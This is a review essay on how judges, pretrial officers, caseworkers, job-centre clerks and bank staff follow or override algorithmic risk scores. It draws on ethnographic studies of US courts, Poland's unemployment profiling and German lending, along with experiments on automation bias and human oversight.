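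In a welfare agency, the managers who commissioned a fraud model would therefore be expected to trust it more than its developers or the claimants' lawyers do. Caseworkers are harder to place because they are far from the model's construction but see its mistakes every day, so they may be more doubtful than their managers. Developers can be overconfident too. Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) argued that climate modellers sometimes overrated their own simulations, and that other atmospheric scientists could be better placed to see the faults.

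### How a score acquires authority

Anthropologists study expertise as something people do rather than something they possess. *Enactments of Expertise* (Carr, 2010), a review of this research, describes expertise as interactional because it involves the producers of knowledge, its consumers and the objects between them, and as ideological because it depends on shared beliefs about which kinds of knowledge deserve respect.

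A risk score could gain authority through such interactions. It may appear at the top of the report, or a pretrial officer may read it aloud before anyone has described the defendant. If so, how often judges follow the score should change with its presentation, even when its accuracy stays the same. A court could test this by giving some judges a plain PSA score and others the same score under a red "high risk" banner. If both groups followed the score equally often, that would count against the idea.

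Eyal treats expertise as a network of people, devices, concepts and institutions. Airline pilots, for example, mark critical speeds on the airspeed dial with small markers called speed bugs. Instead of remembering those speeds, they only have to judge how close the needle is to a marker. In Eyal's view, the cockpit's design has spread the task across people and instruments rather than taken away the pilots' skill.

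The PSA depends on a similar network of court records, definitions, software and staff. In Jonathan Mercedes's case, the network worked because the judge knew what counts as a pending charge. The same tool should therefore deserve more trust in some courthouses than in others. If error rates barely differed between offices with good records and offices with bad ones, that would be evidence against Eyal's account.

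### From the front desk to the software team

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because they have wide discretion and too little time. They cope by sorting people into categories and rationing their attention. This suggests that they would treat a score as another way to manage their workload, following it when it saves time and working around it when it doesn't.

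Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers had moved much of this discretion away from the officials who deal with the public. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but software structures their work. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases, while the staff build it, maintain it and answer questions from the public. Their examples included Dutch student grants and traffic fines, where a few facts settle most cases. The system's designers then hold the discretion, as they turn the words of a statute into exact conditions.

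The risk tools involve such design choices too. Whoever picks the comparison group for COMPAS, or draws up the local chart that links PSA scores to release conditions, affects every later case, and nobody can learn about that choice from a judge's override rate. If Bovens and Zouridis are right, both decisions and mistakes should become more alike across offices. If Lipsky's workers have kept their discretion, they may now use it in data entry, for example when a caseworker picks the code that avoids an automatic refusal. Lipsky's account is more likely to hold for bail than for student grants, because a judge has to weigh facts that do not fit into a form.

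### Blame and divided interests

Officials may also follow a system's recommendation because doing so protects them from blame, a benefit called reputational cover. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how organisations limit blame by having staff follow set procedures, so that critics cannot point to a personal judgment. Porter reports a similar motive among accountants, who could be sued if a favourable opinion they published about a company proved wrong.

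A simple calculation shows how strong this motive could be. Suppose an official believes that a yes-or-no output is wrong with probability *r*. Following a wrong output brings an amount of blame *F*, and overriding a correct one brings an amount *O*. The expected blame is *r* × *F* for following and (1 − *r*) × *O* for overriding, so an official who cares only about blame overrides when

*r* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

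If wrongly following the system and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, an official who wants to minimise blame will override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right, which also produces the most correct decisions. If wrongly overriding brings four times as much blame as wrongly following, the official will override only when more than 80 per cent sure that the output is wrong, and so will knowingly follow some outputs that are probably wrong.

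Blame also depends on which mistakes other people can see. A released defendant who commits a crime may end up in the newspapers, while nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Judges who fear blame are therefore likely to override recommendations to release more readily than recommendations to detain. Automation bias alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a reason to doubt that following a system protects the people who follow it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system, even if the operator had little control over it. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.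 In the formula, *F* then stays high and deference gives little protection from blame. Both accounts could hold at different times, since a recommendation could protect an official until an inquiry finds that the tool is faulty.

Principal-agent theory, from economics, concerns a principal who delegates a task to an agent and cannot fully see what the agent does. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, apply it to people who use algorithms. Monitoring an algorithm closely defeats the purpose of delegating to it, just as a car owner who watched every step of a repair might as well do the repair. An algorithm has no motives of its own, but its outputs can still diverge from what the user wants, because its designers put commercial interests first or accidentally introduced a bias. Dowding and Taylor conclude that individual users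 cannot solve this problem alone and need institutions that help them evaluate and choose between systems.

Dowding and Taylor limit their argument to harms that fall on the algorithm's users. In courts and benefit offices, much of the harm falls on defendants and claimants, who have no say in which system the institution uses. Officials therefore have less reason to monitor the software than a car owner has to monitor a mechanic, and over-deference should grow as more of the harm from errors falls on people other than those who rely on the system. Mortgage lending could provide a test, because Fannie Mae has freed some lenders from guarantees about borrowers' undisclosed debts. Those lenders should search less hard for such debts than lenders who still bear the risk.

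### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If researchers find that officials follow a tool in 95 per cent of cases, almost any of these explanations could account for it. To tell them apart, researchers need to see what happens when one condition changes and the tool stays the same.

| Change around the tool | Expected effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scandal brings hostile critics | More adherence | Officials need a defence against distrust |
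| A rival occupation takes over the scoring | Less adherence by a strong profession | The profession defends its jurisdiction |
| Statisticians join the caseworkers' office | More overrides that are correct | Staff learn enough to judge the model |
| Officials lose protection for following the tool | Less adherence | Deference no longer gives cover |
| Lenders have to bear the loss on bad loans | More checking | Errors now cost the people who rely on the tool |

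Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, points out that organisations suppressed doubts long before they used AI, and cites Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Przegalinska adds that algorithms can make patterns in decisions visible and easier to challenge. An inquiry may establish that a welfare agency trusted its software too much, but the agency may have been just as uncritical of its paper files. To tell whether the software made a difference, researchers need records from before it was adopted, or a similar agency that never adopted it.

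## Ethnographies and interviews: how judges, caseworkers and lenders treat scores

Researchers have watched and interviewed officials who receive scores in American courts and child welfare offices, Polish job centres and German banks. Most of the judges ignored the scores or used them selectively. The Polish clerks accepted nearly every result, although they were critical of the system.

### Judges who ignore the output

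Some of the best evidence of decoupling comes from American courts. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, examines judges and prosecutors who worked with a pretrial risk tool. Esthappan (2024) reports in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that judges in one southern county saw the scores as a way to police their discretion and take the skill out of their work, and in effect ignored them. Christin later compared findings with Sarah Brayne, who had studied the Los Angeles police. Both had found the strongest resistance where managers could also use the tools to monitor staff.

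*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a tool that judges ignored for more mundane reasons. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania's courts have had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. The total, from 0 to 18, puts a person at low, typical or high risk of another conviction within three years of leaving prison. The judge sees neither the total nor the category. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information" to suggest that the judge order a background report. Otherwise it shows "NA".

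Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Five called the tool useless or worthless. Others had never noticed it, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used it.

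Pruss attributes this more to organisational factors than to distrust of algorithms. Judges already had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and nearly half did not find the reports helpful. The commission had also weakened the tool, which legislators had demanded in 2010. After more than 100 overwhelmingly negative public testimonies, the commission settled on a version that hid the scores. The pandemic then derailed the campaign to tell judges about the tool. Judicial training may not have reached them anyway, since one judge was attending an online session in the background while talking to Pruss.

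Many of the judges objected to risk scores, most often because a number leaves out the defendant's humanity. But a slim majority supported using them at some stage of a criminal case. Of the four judges who vocally advocated risk assessment, only one regularly consulted this instrument.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues. This bias makes the finding more convincing, because even these judges ignored the tool. The commission's own figures also show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. However, a two-word prompt is a poor test of how judges respond to risk scores in general.

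### Scores that officials use when they help

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who see scores, in four large urban courts in different regions of the United States. They made up 44 per cent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one court and interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders.

A typical hearing lasted about five minutes, and some judges relied on the score more when they had less time. One of them, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, normally looked for the reasons behind a high score before deciding whether to agree with it. When rushed, Judge Brown opened the file and went straight to the score.

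Many judges also practised selective adherence, meaning they followed the system mainly when its scores matched what they already believed or wanted. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched Garcia detain a low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

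The second departure is easier to defend than the first. The tool did not factor in weapons, so the judge had evidence that the system had not used, which is one of Lange's four grounds for withholding deference. In the first case, the tool had already factored in the criminal record, and the judge thought it gave the record too much weight. That may be right for old convictions, but it needs some evidence that the tool overweights them.

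Judges also used scores to protect their reputations. Judge Hall admitted citing a low score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by saying that a statistically validated tool guided the decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite" the score and added a brief remark about the case. As the argument about blame predicts, they feared news stories about people they had released more than criticism for jailing people at low risk.

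Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews only partly support this, since Judge Hall used a score to defend leniency and Judge Garcia ignored one to be lenient. They better support Esthappan's broader claim that a score is a resource judges use or ignore as the situation requires.

Judges' trust in a score also depended on who had prepared it. Judges in the southern court hardly knew their pretrial officers and doubted the scores more than judges elsewhere did. This fits the idea that people who cannot assess a model rely instead on what they know of the people presenting it.

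Child welfare workers also used scores selectively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decide whether the government should intervene in a family. The workers paid attention to extremely high and low scores and disregarded those in the middle. One of Esthappan's judges described the same habit, which is sensible because a middling score shows little more than that the case resembles most others.

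When the workers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors, and didn't account for context. They seldom changed their decision to match the score. Yet Eiermann and colleagues did not find the resistance on principle that Christin saw among judges. The workers' explanations may have been correct, or they may have been excuses for keeping to a decision already made. The transcripts can't show which, because they don't record what later happened to the child.

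### Overrides outside the courtroom

In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied the pretrial officers who prepare scores before hearings. They do this largely out of public view, whereas judges override scores in open court. Riley interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings.

Officers in Virginia interview defendants in jail, score them and use a chart to convert the score into a recommendation to release or detain. They may override the recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15 per cent of cases. Some officers avoided the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances alongside it. In one jurisdiction with no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services found a way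 to add her supervisors' written narratives to the case files.

Other officers changed the inputs to the score. One told Riley that in borderline cases they would go back and alter the entries on employment and drug abuse to see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, they sometimes kept the new version. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. In a single office, one officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while another required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Two officers could therefore give the same defendant different scores without either meaning to override anything.

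Pretrial officers suspected some jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging it. Those defendants went to court without a score, which a judge could take as a refusal to cooperate.

Several officers overrode the tool because they were concerned about risks it did not measure. One recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin every day, fearing that they would die if released. The tool predicted missed hearings and new arrests but not self-harm, so the officer could accept its prediction and still reject its recommendation.

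Others were afraid of blame. One officer recommended against bond for people charged with rape, whatever the tool's output, so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if a released defendant attacked someone. The officer was happy to override the computer and "let the judge override me". Another agency with the same fear printed a disclaimer on every report, stating that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect any staff member's opinion. Officials can therefore protect themselves from blame either by following a tool or by taking the harsher position and leaving the risky decision to someone more senior.

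### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, job centres across Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I could get job placement and, where justified, a few other services. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, and faced penalties if they did not cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work and had no right to join any regular programme. According to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*, the software put 2 per cent of people in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

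Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstructed how the labour ministry built the system, using internal documents and interviews with 12 people who took part in its development or in the related legislation. The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software took the answers to eight of them, such as age and education, from existing records. A clerk entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed options. The calculation then had four steps:

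1. Each answer, or combination of answers, received 0 to 8 points, with more points for lower "employability".
2. The software added the points into two totals, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to enter or return to it.
3. It multiplied the totals by set coefficients.
4. It compared the results with fixed boundaries and recommended a profile.

Ministry officials and job centre staff settled the initial points in discussion. Nobody estimated people's actual chances of finding work, so the score did not predict anything, although it looks like a risk score. A statistician then tuned the formula to put about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. The ministry later changed these targets to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, which by its own estimate would affect hundreds of thousands of people. A person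 could move to a different profile even if nothing in their life had changed. The shares that Niklas reported match neither set of targets, so the tuning does not seem to have worked as planned.

The fixed answers also contained judgments that clerks might not have shared. One question asked what people were able to do to improve their chances of finding work. Under the ministry's handbook, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a sign of a good attitude, including working without a contract, which Polish labour law is meant to prevent.

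Polish clerks made the final decision on the profiles an algorithm produced, but they corrected fewer than 4 per cent of them. They had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks so rarely overruled an algorithm they criticised. They concluded that the reluctance depended on the setting, including policy and how offices were run. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) sorted the influences on clerks' oversight into four types.

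| Type of factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it |
| Organisation | Job centres were short of staff |
| Professionalism | Clerks differed in how far they took responsibility for the decision |
| Technology | The questionnaire allowed one main reason for registering, even if a person had several |

The 4 per cent figure omits clerks who got the result they wanted by adjusting the answers. According to Niklas, many clerks treated the computer's result as final, others made it part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. If clerks processed 1,000 people, openly changed 40 profiles and quietly steered the answers for another 100 (an invented number), the official adherence rate would be 96 per cent, even though clerks had determined the profile in 140 cases. The research establishes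 that clerks sometimes steered the answers, but not how often.

Even so, this looks like over-deference. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to produce groups of a certain size, so clerks who treated the result as final had little reason to think it was right. They could not easily have discovered this, because the ministry kept the scoring secret, saying the unemployed would manipulate it.

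The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, obtained the questionnaire and formula after an administrative court confirmed in 2016 that the formula was public information. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, listed the personal data it used. The ruling was not based on whether the profiles met people's needs. A new government withdrew profiling in 2019.

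### Loan staff and the yellow light

German banks' lending procedures allow for disagreement. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (*Crediting Humans*, 2025) studied consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, financial supervisors and representatives of Schufa, a German credit referencing agency.

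In the process they describe, software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and displays a coloured light. Front-desk staff should generally approve the loan on green and reject it on red. Yellow means the system reached no clear result, and the application goes to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

Staff can also depart from or bypass the system in unusual cases. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily last until then, but the system would count him as having no income. Another banker recalled an employee who arranged a home loan for parents on parental leave by doing everything manually. In both cases the staff knew something important that they could not enter in the form.

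The same freedom also lets lenders refuse loans for worse reasons. An adviser complained that the credit department would turn down a sound business because a different borrower in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would refuse a loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad feeling about it. The applicant may then lose the chance to buy a home, which is a greater loss than the interest the bank forgoes.

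The yellow light helps only when the system detects uncertainty. If an applicant enters the wrong income and the result is green, an analyst will not see the case unless someone at the front desk notices the mistake. Staff may also expect too much of the software. Some daily users called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An employee who thinks the system learns from past loans may assume it has learned to deal with severance payments.

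Züger and colleagues also expect staff to be more cautious if their bonuses depend on accurate forecasts than if they depend on lending volume, and less willing to contradict the system if one wrong decision could have serious consequences. These are plausible inferences from interviews, many of them with managers and outside specialists. Züger and colleagues did not observe loan decisions or count how often staff overturned a red light.

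### How often officials follow scores, and with what results

Interviews can show why people follow or ignore scores, but they are a poor way to measure how often. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), which Esthappan cites, 79 per cent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations of pretrial tools. This need not contradict the interviews, because a decision can match a recommendation the judge never read. For example, a Pennsylvania judge who orders a report after every trial complies with every "Additional Information" prompt without looking at the form.

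People's accounts of their own independence also call for some caution. Nine of the judges in Pruss's study volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of them thought this was true of themselves. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Officials who see themselves this way may underestimate how much a score affects them, and automation bias is hard for people to report because they don't notice it in themselves.

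Riley began with places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations and whose plans included risk tools, so behaviour there may differ from behaviour in courts that adopted a tool reluctantly. Riley's Virginia interviews covered 22 of the state's 35 pretrial agencies, so they are a better guide to that state than to the country.

Fieldwork also cannot show whether overrides improved decisions. Nobody can tell whether Judge Garcia was right to detain the defendant with the extended magazine, although a bank could check later whether the German couple with the severance payment repaid a loan. Researchers need records of many cases and their outcomes to judge overrides as a group.

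### Why Polish clerks deferred more than American judges

Part of the contrast comes from the type of evidence, since the Polish figure is an official count of corrections and most of what is known about the judges comes from their own accounts. But the jobs also differed, including in how much work it took to agree or disagree.

| Officials | To follow the output | To depart from it |
|---|---|---|
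| Pennsylvania judges | Order a report that can take 60 days or more | Ignore two words on a form |
| Virginia pretrial officers | Pass on the recommendation | Write a reason, in no more than 15 per cent of cases |
| Polish clerks | Accept the profile | Justify the change |

A heavy workload therefore makes some officials more likely to follow a tool and others more likely to ignore it. It gives a clerk a reason to accept the profile and a Pennsylvania judge a reason to ignore the prompt, especially if the defendant would spend the extra weeks in jail. Judges who are short of time also defer when reading the number is the quickest way to decide, as it was for Judge Brown. New Jersey's judges have to give reasons for departing from a recommendation, so they are likely to follow their tool more often than Pennsylvania's judges follow theirs.

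The clerks also could not do their job without the software. They had to answer every question before it assigned a profile, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. A judge can pass sentence without looking at a risk tool, but a clerk could get around the software only by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted.

Status probably affected how officials reacted to being watched. Christin's judges resented scores as a form of surveillance and ignored them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list electronic surveillance among the reasons Polish clerks did not overrule the computer. A judge whose authority comes from the law or an election can safely ignore a tool, and one told Pruss that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". A clerk in a local job centre has much less protection. Virginia's pretrial officers seem to be somewhere in between, since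 they often disagreed with the tool but sometimes preferred to do so where nobody would notice.

Virginia's officers could see their target, a limit on how often they could override scores, and could look for ways around it, but Poland's ministry built its target into the formula, where clerks could not see it. The ministry also wanted to regain control over the way independent local offices distributed help, and it reported in 2015 that the algorithm had greatly reduced variation between employees' decisions.

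Finally, the clerks had little to gain by disagreeing. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on a programme. Moving someone from profile III to profile II let them apply but did not create another place. Some job centre staff who helped design the system welcomed it because it reduced the number of people with access to programmes. They believed that most people in profile III had registered for health insurance or other benefits and did not want a job. A clerk who agreed with them could have accepted nearly every profile without trusting the software.

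## Laboratory and survey experiments on following algorithmic advice

Interviewers can seldom establish whether an official who agreed with a score would have decided differently without it. Experimenters can find out by giving people the same case and showing the advice to only some of them, chosen at random, or by planting mistakes in the advice. Most participants are members of the public, but some experiments have recruited judges, police officers, civil servants and bankers.

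### Early findings that pointed in opposite directions

Much of the early work on automation bias used simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments, some with the help of an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. Researchers call these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

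*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people were less likely to choose a statistical model's forecasts over their own after watching the model make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat them. Participants made forecasts, for example about how well business school applicants would do, and could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to the model's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice and varied whether it supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people. Laypeople followed the advice more closely when they were told it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

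The results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's generally had not. Judges rarely find out whether a risk score was right, so they have few chances to develop the aversion that Dietvorst observed. Their hostility to scores probably has other causes, such as the resentment of surveillance that Christin found.

### Predicting what a defendant will do

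Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how laypeople use a pretrial risk score. They built a model from the records of 47,141 released defendants, of whom 29.8 per cent had missed court or been rearrested. It was about as accurate as COMPAS or the PSA. Each of 554 online participants then read 25 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10 per cent, how likely each defendant was to do either. A random group also saw the model's estimate. Participants earned more for better predictions, according to the formula

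reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30 per cent for a defendant who did neither therefore earned 0.91.

| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

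People who saw the model's score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the model alone. They also could not tell how well they or the model were doing. More confident participants made worse predictions, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence as how far it moved people's predictions, divided by the gap between the score and the average prediction made without it. If people without the score predict 30 per cent on average, the score is 50 per cent and people who see it predict 42 per cent, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence in the study was 0.61. When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants adjusted the score upwards in 30 per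 cent of predictions about black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. Part of the gap arose because participants reacted to long criminal records, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants.

Participants in the experiment had almost no good reason to depart from the score. They saw the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, so they lacked the outside evidence that Lange accepts as a reason for withholding deference, such as a judge's knowledge of a treatment programme. The ten people who said they had followed the score completely earned the highest average reward, as the track-record argument predicts.

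Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found a much smaller effect in a similar task. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. That figure includes cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If, hypothetically, the two agreed in 70 per cent of cases, participants would have switched in 23 per cent of the disagreements. Yes-or-no answers also don't record smaller shifts, since someone whose estimate of the risk rises from 30 to 42 per cent still predicts that the defendant will stay out of trouble.

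### When a score changes how people weigh risk

A decision to detain someone depends on how likely they are to reoffend and on how much risk justifies jail. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score affects only the estimate of likelihood. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption with 2,140 laypeople, who made simulated decisions about either pretrial release or government home improvement loans.

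The experiment compared people who had seen a risk score with people who had not but perceived the same risk. If the scores had changed only people's estimates of risk, the two groups would have detained defendants or refused loans equally often. In the pretrial task, people who saw scores responded more sharply as perceived risk rose, and this shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan task, people who saw scores were more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. The scores made people's predictions more accurate in both tasks.

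A loan officer who disagrees with a risk score may still turn down more applicants, because seeing the score has drawn attention to default and away from the purpose of the loan. The agency's lending policy would then have changed without anyone deciding to change it. This effect would not show up in an adherence rate, which measures only how often officers follow the score.

Green and Chen also describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The experiment did not measure perceived risk separately, so it is unclear whether the judges weighed risk differently or only changed their estimates of it.

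### Advice that matches a stereotype or a hunch

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The researchers interpreted this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. But the comparison would not detect people's excessive trust in official-looking predictions in general.

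The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm. This pattern, called selective adherence, suggests that people can use an algorithm's prediction to make a prejudice they already hold seem legitimate.

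The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the scandal over the Dutch tax authority's treatment of families who received childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The officials may also have been more careful about how their answers would look. Either way, the scandal may have changed the behaviour of civil servants, the group that matters most, so the results from citizens are a poor guide to how civil servants behave.

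Dutch police officers did adhere selectively in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), an experiment in which Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave them recommendations from a realistic mock policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. This protects the public from some bad recommendations, but good ones then have the least effect on the officers who most need correcting. The interviews with American judges suggested the same pattern, but in this experiment the researchers controlled which advice each officer received.

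### People asked to oversee a system

In Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), 292 participants could take a prediction from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person, and they chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. They chose it 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its predictions, but being able to do so reduced the accuracy of the final decisions. Participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where human review adds most. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite this result in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) as a reason to doubt that human oversight corrects algorithms' errors.

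*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 people in the same countries to serve as "applicants", who did sums against the clock and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. The professionals earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

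About a third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. Both systems showed an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic.

The professionals mostly disregarded the system's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair system no more than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

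Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system professionals discriminated against women and Italians. A weak influence can have this effect if it is always in the same direction, while the preferences of individual reviewers partly cancel out. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice", but this describes their average behaviour, which did not protect the applicants.

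Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when its advice matched those preferences. Their results only partly support this. Personal preferences did affect choices, but just as much when no system was involved, so the professionals may have been applying the same preferences throughout.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such feedback is harder to give in hiring, where there may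 be no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer has to apply discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and cannot simply adopt the developer's statistical measure of fairness.

### When explanations help

Explanations might help people catch a system's mistakes, or only make the system look competent. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. The police officers in Selten's study trusted recommendations no more with explanations than without them.

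In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people across five studies solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. People deferred to fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. When the explanation saved them little effort, it made little difference. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

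For courts and agencies, this favours explanations that point to something an official can look up. An official can compare a line reading "two missed hearings in the past two years" with the court file, but a chart of how strongly each factor influenced a model gives them nothing comparable to check. An explanation can expose a wrong input to a risk score more easily than a wrong prediction, because no explanation can reveal at the hearing whether the defendant will come back.

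In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen varied how they presented scores for pretrial release and loans. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate, but none led people to rely on the score more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Their 199 participants had to choose ingredients that would make a meal healthier. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefits went mainly to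 people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agency that adopted such a design might see the same pattern among its staff.

Asking people to decide before seeing the algorithm's advice helped less with risk scores. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) describes an experiment in which laypeople predicted rearrests, some after recording a provisional answer and some with the score in view from the start. Seeing the score first did not appear to pull participants' answers towards it, so deciding first had no apparent anchoring effect to prevent. Deciding first may even do harm where the system is better than the official, since people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up.

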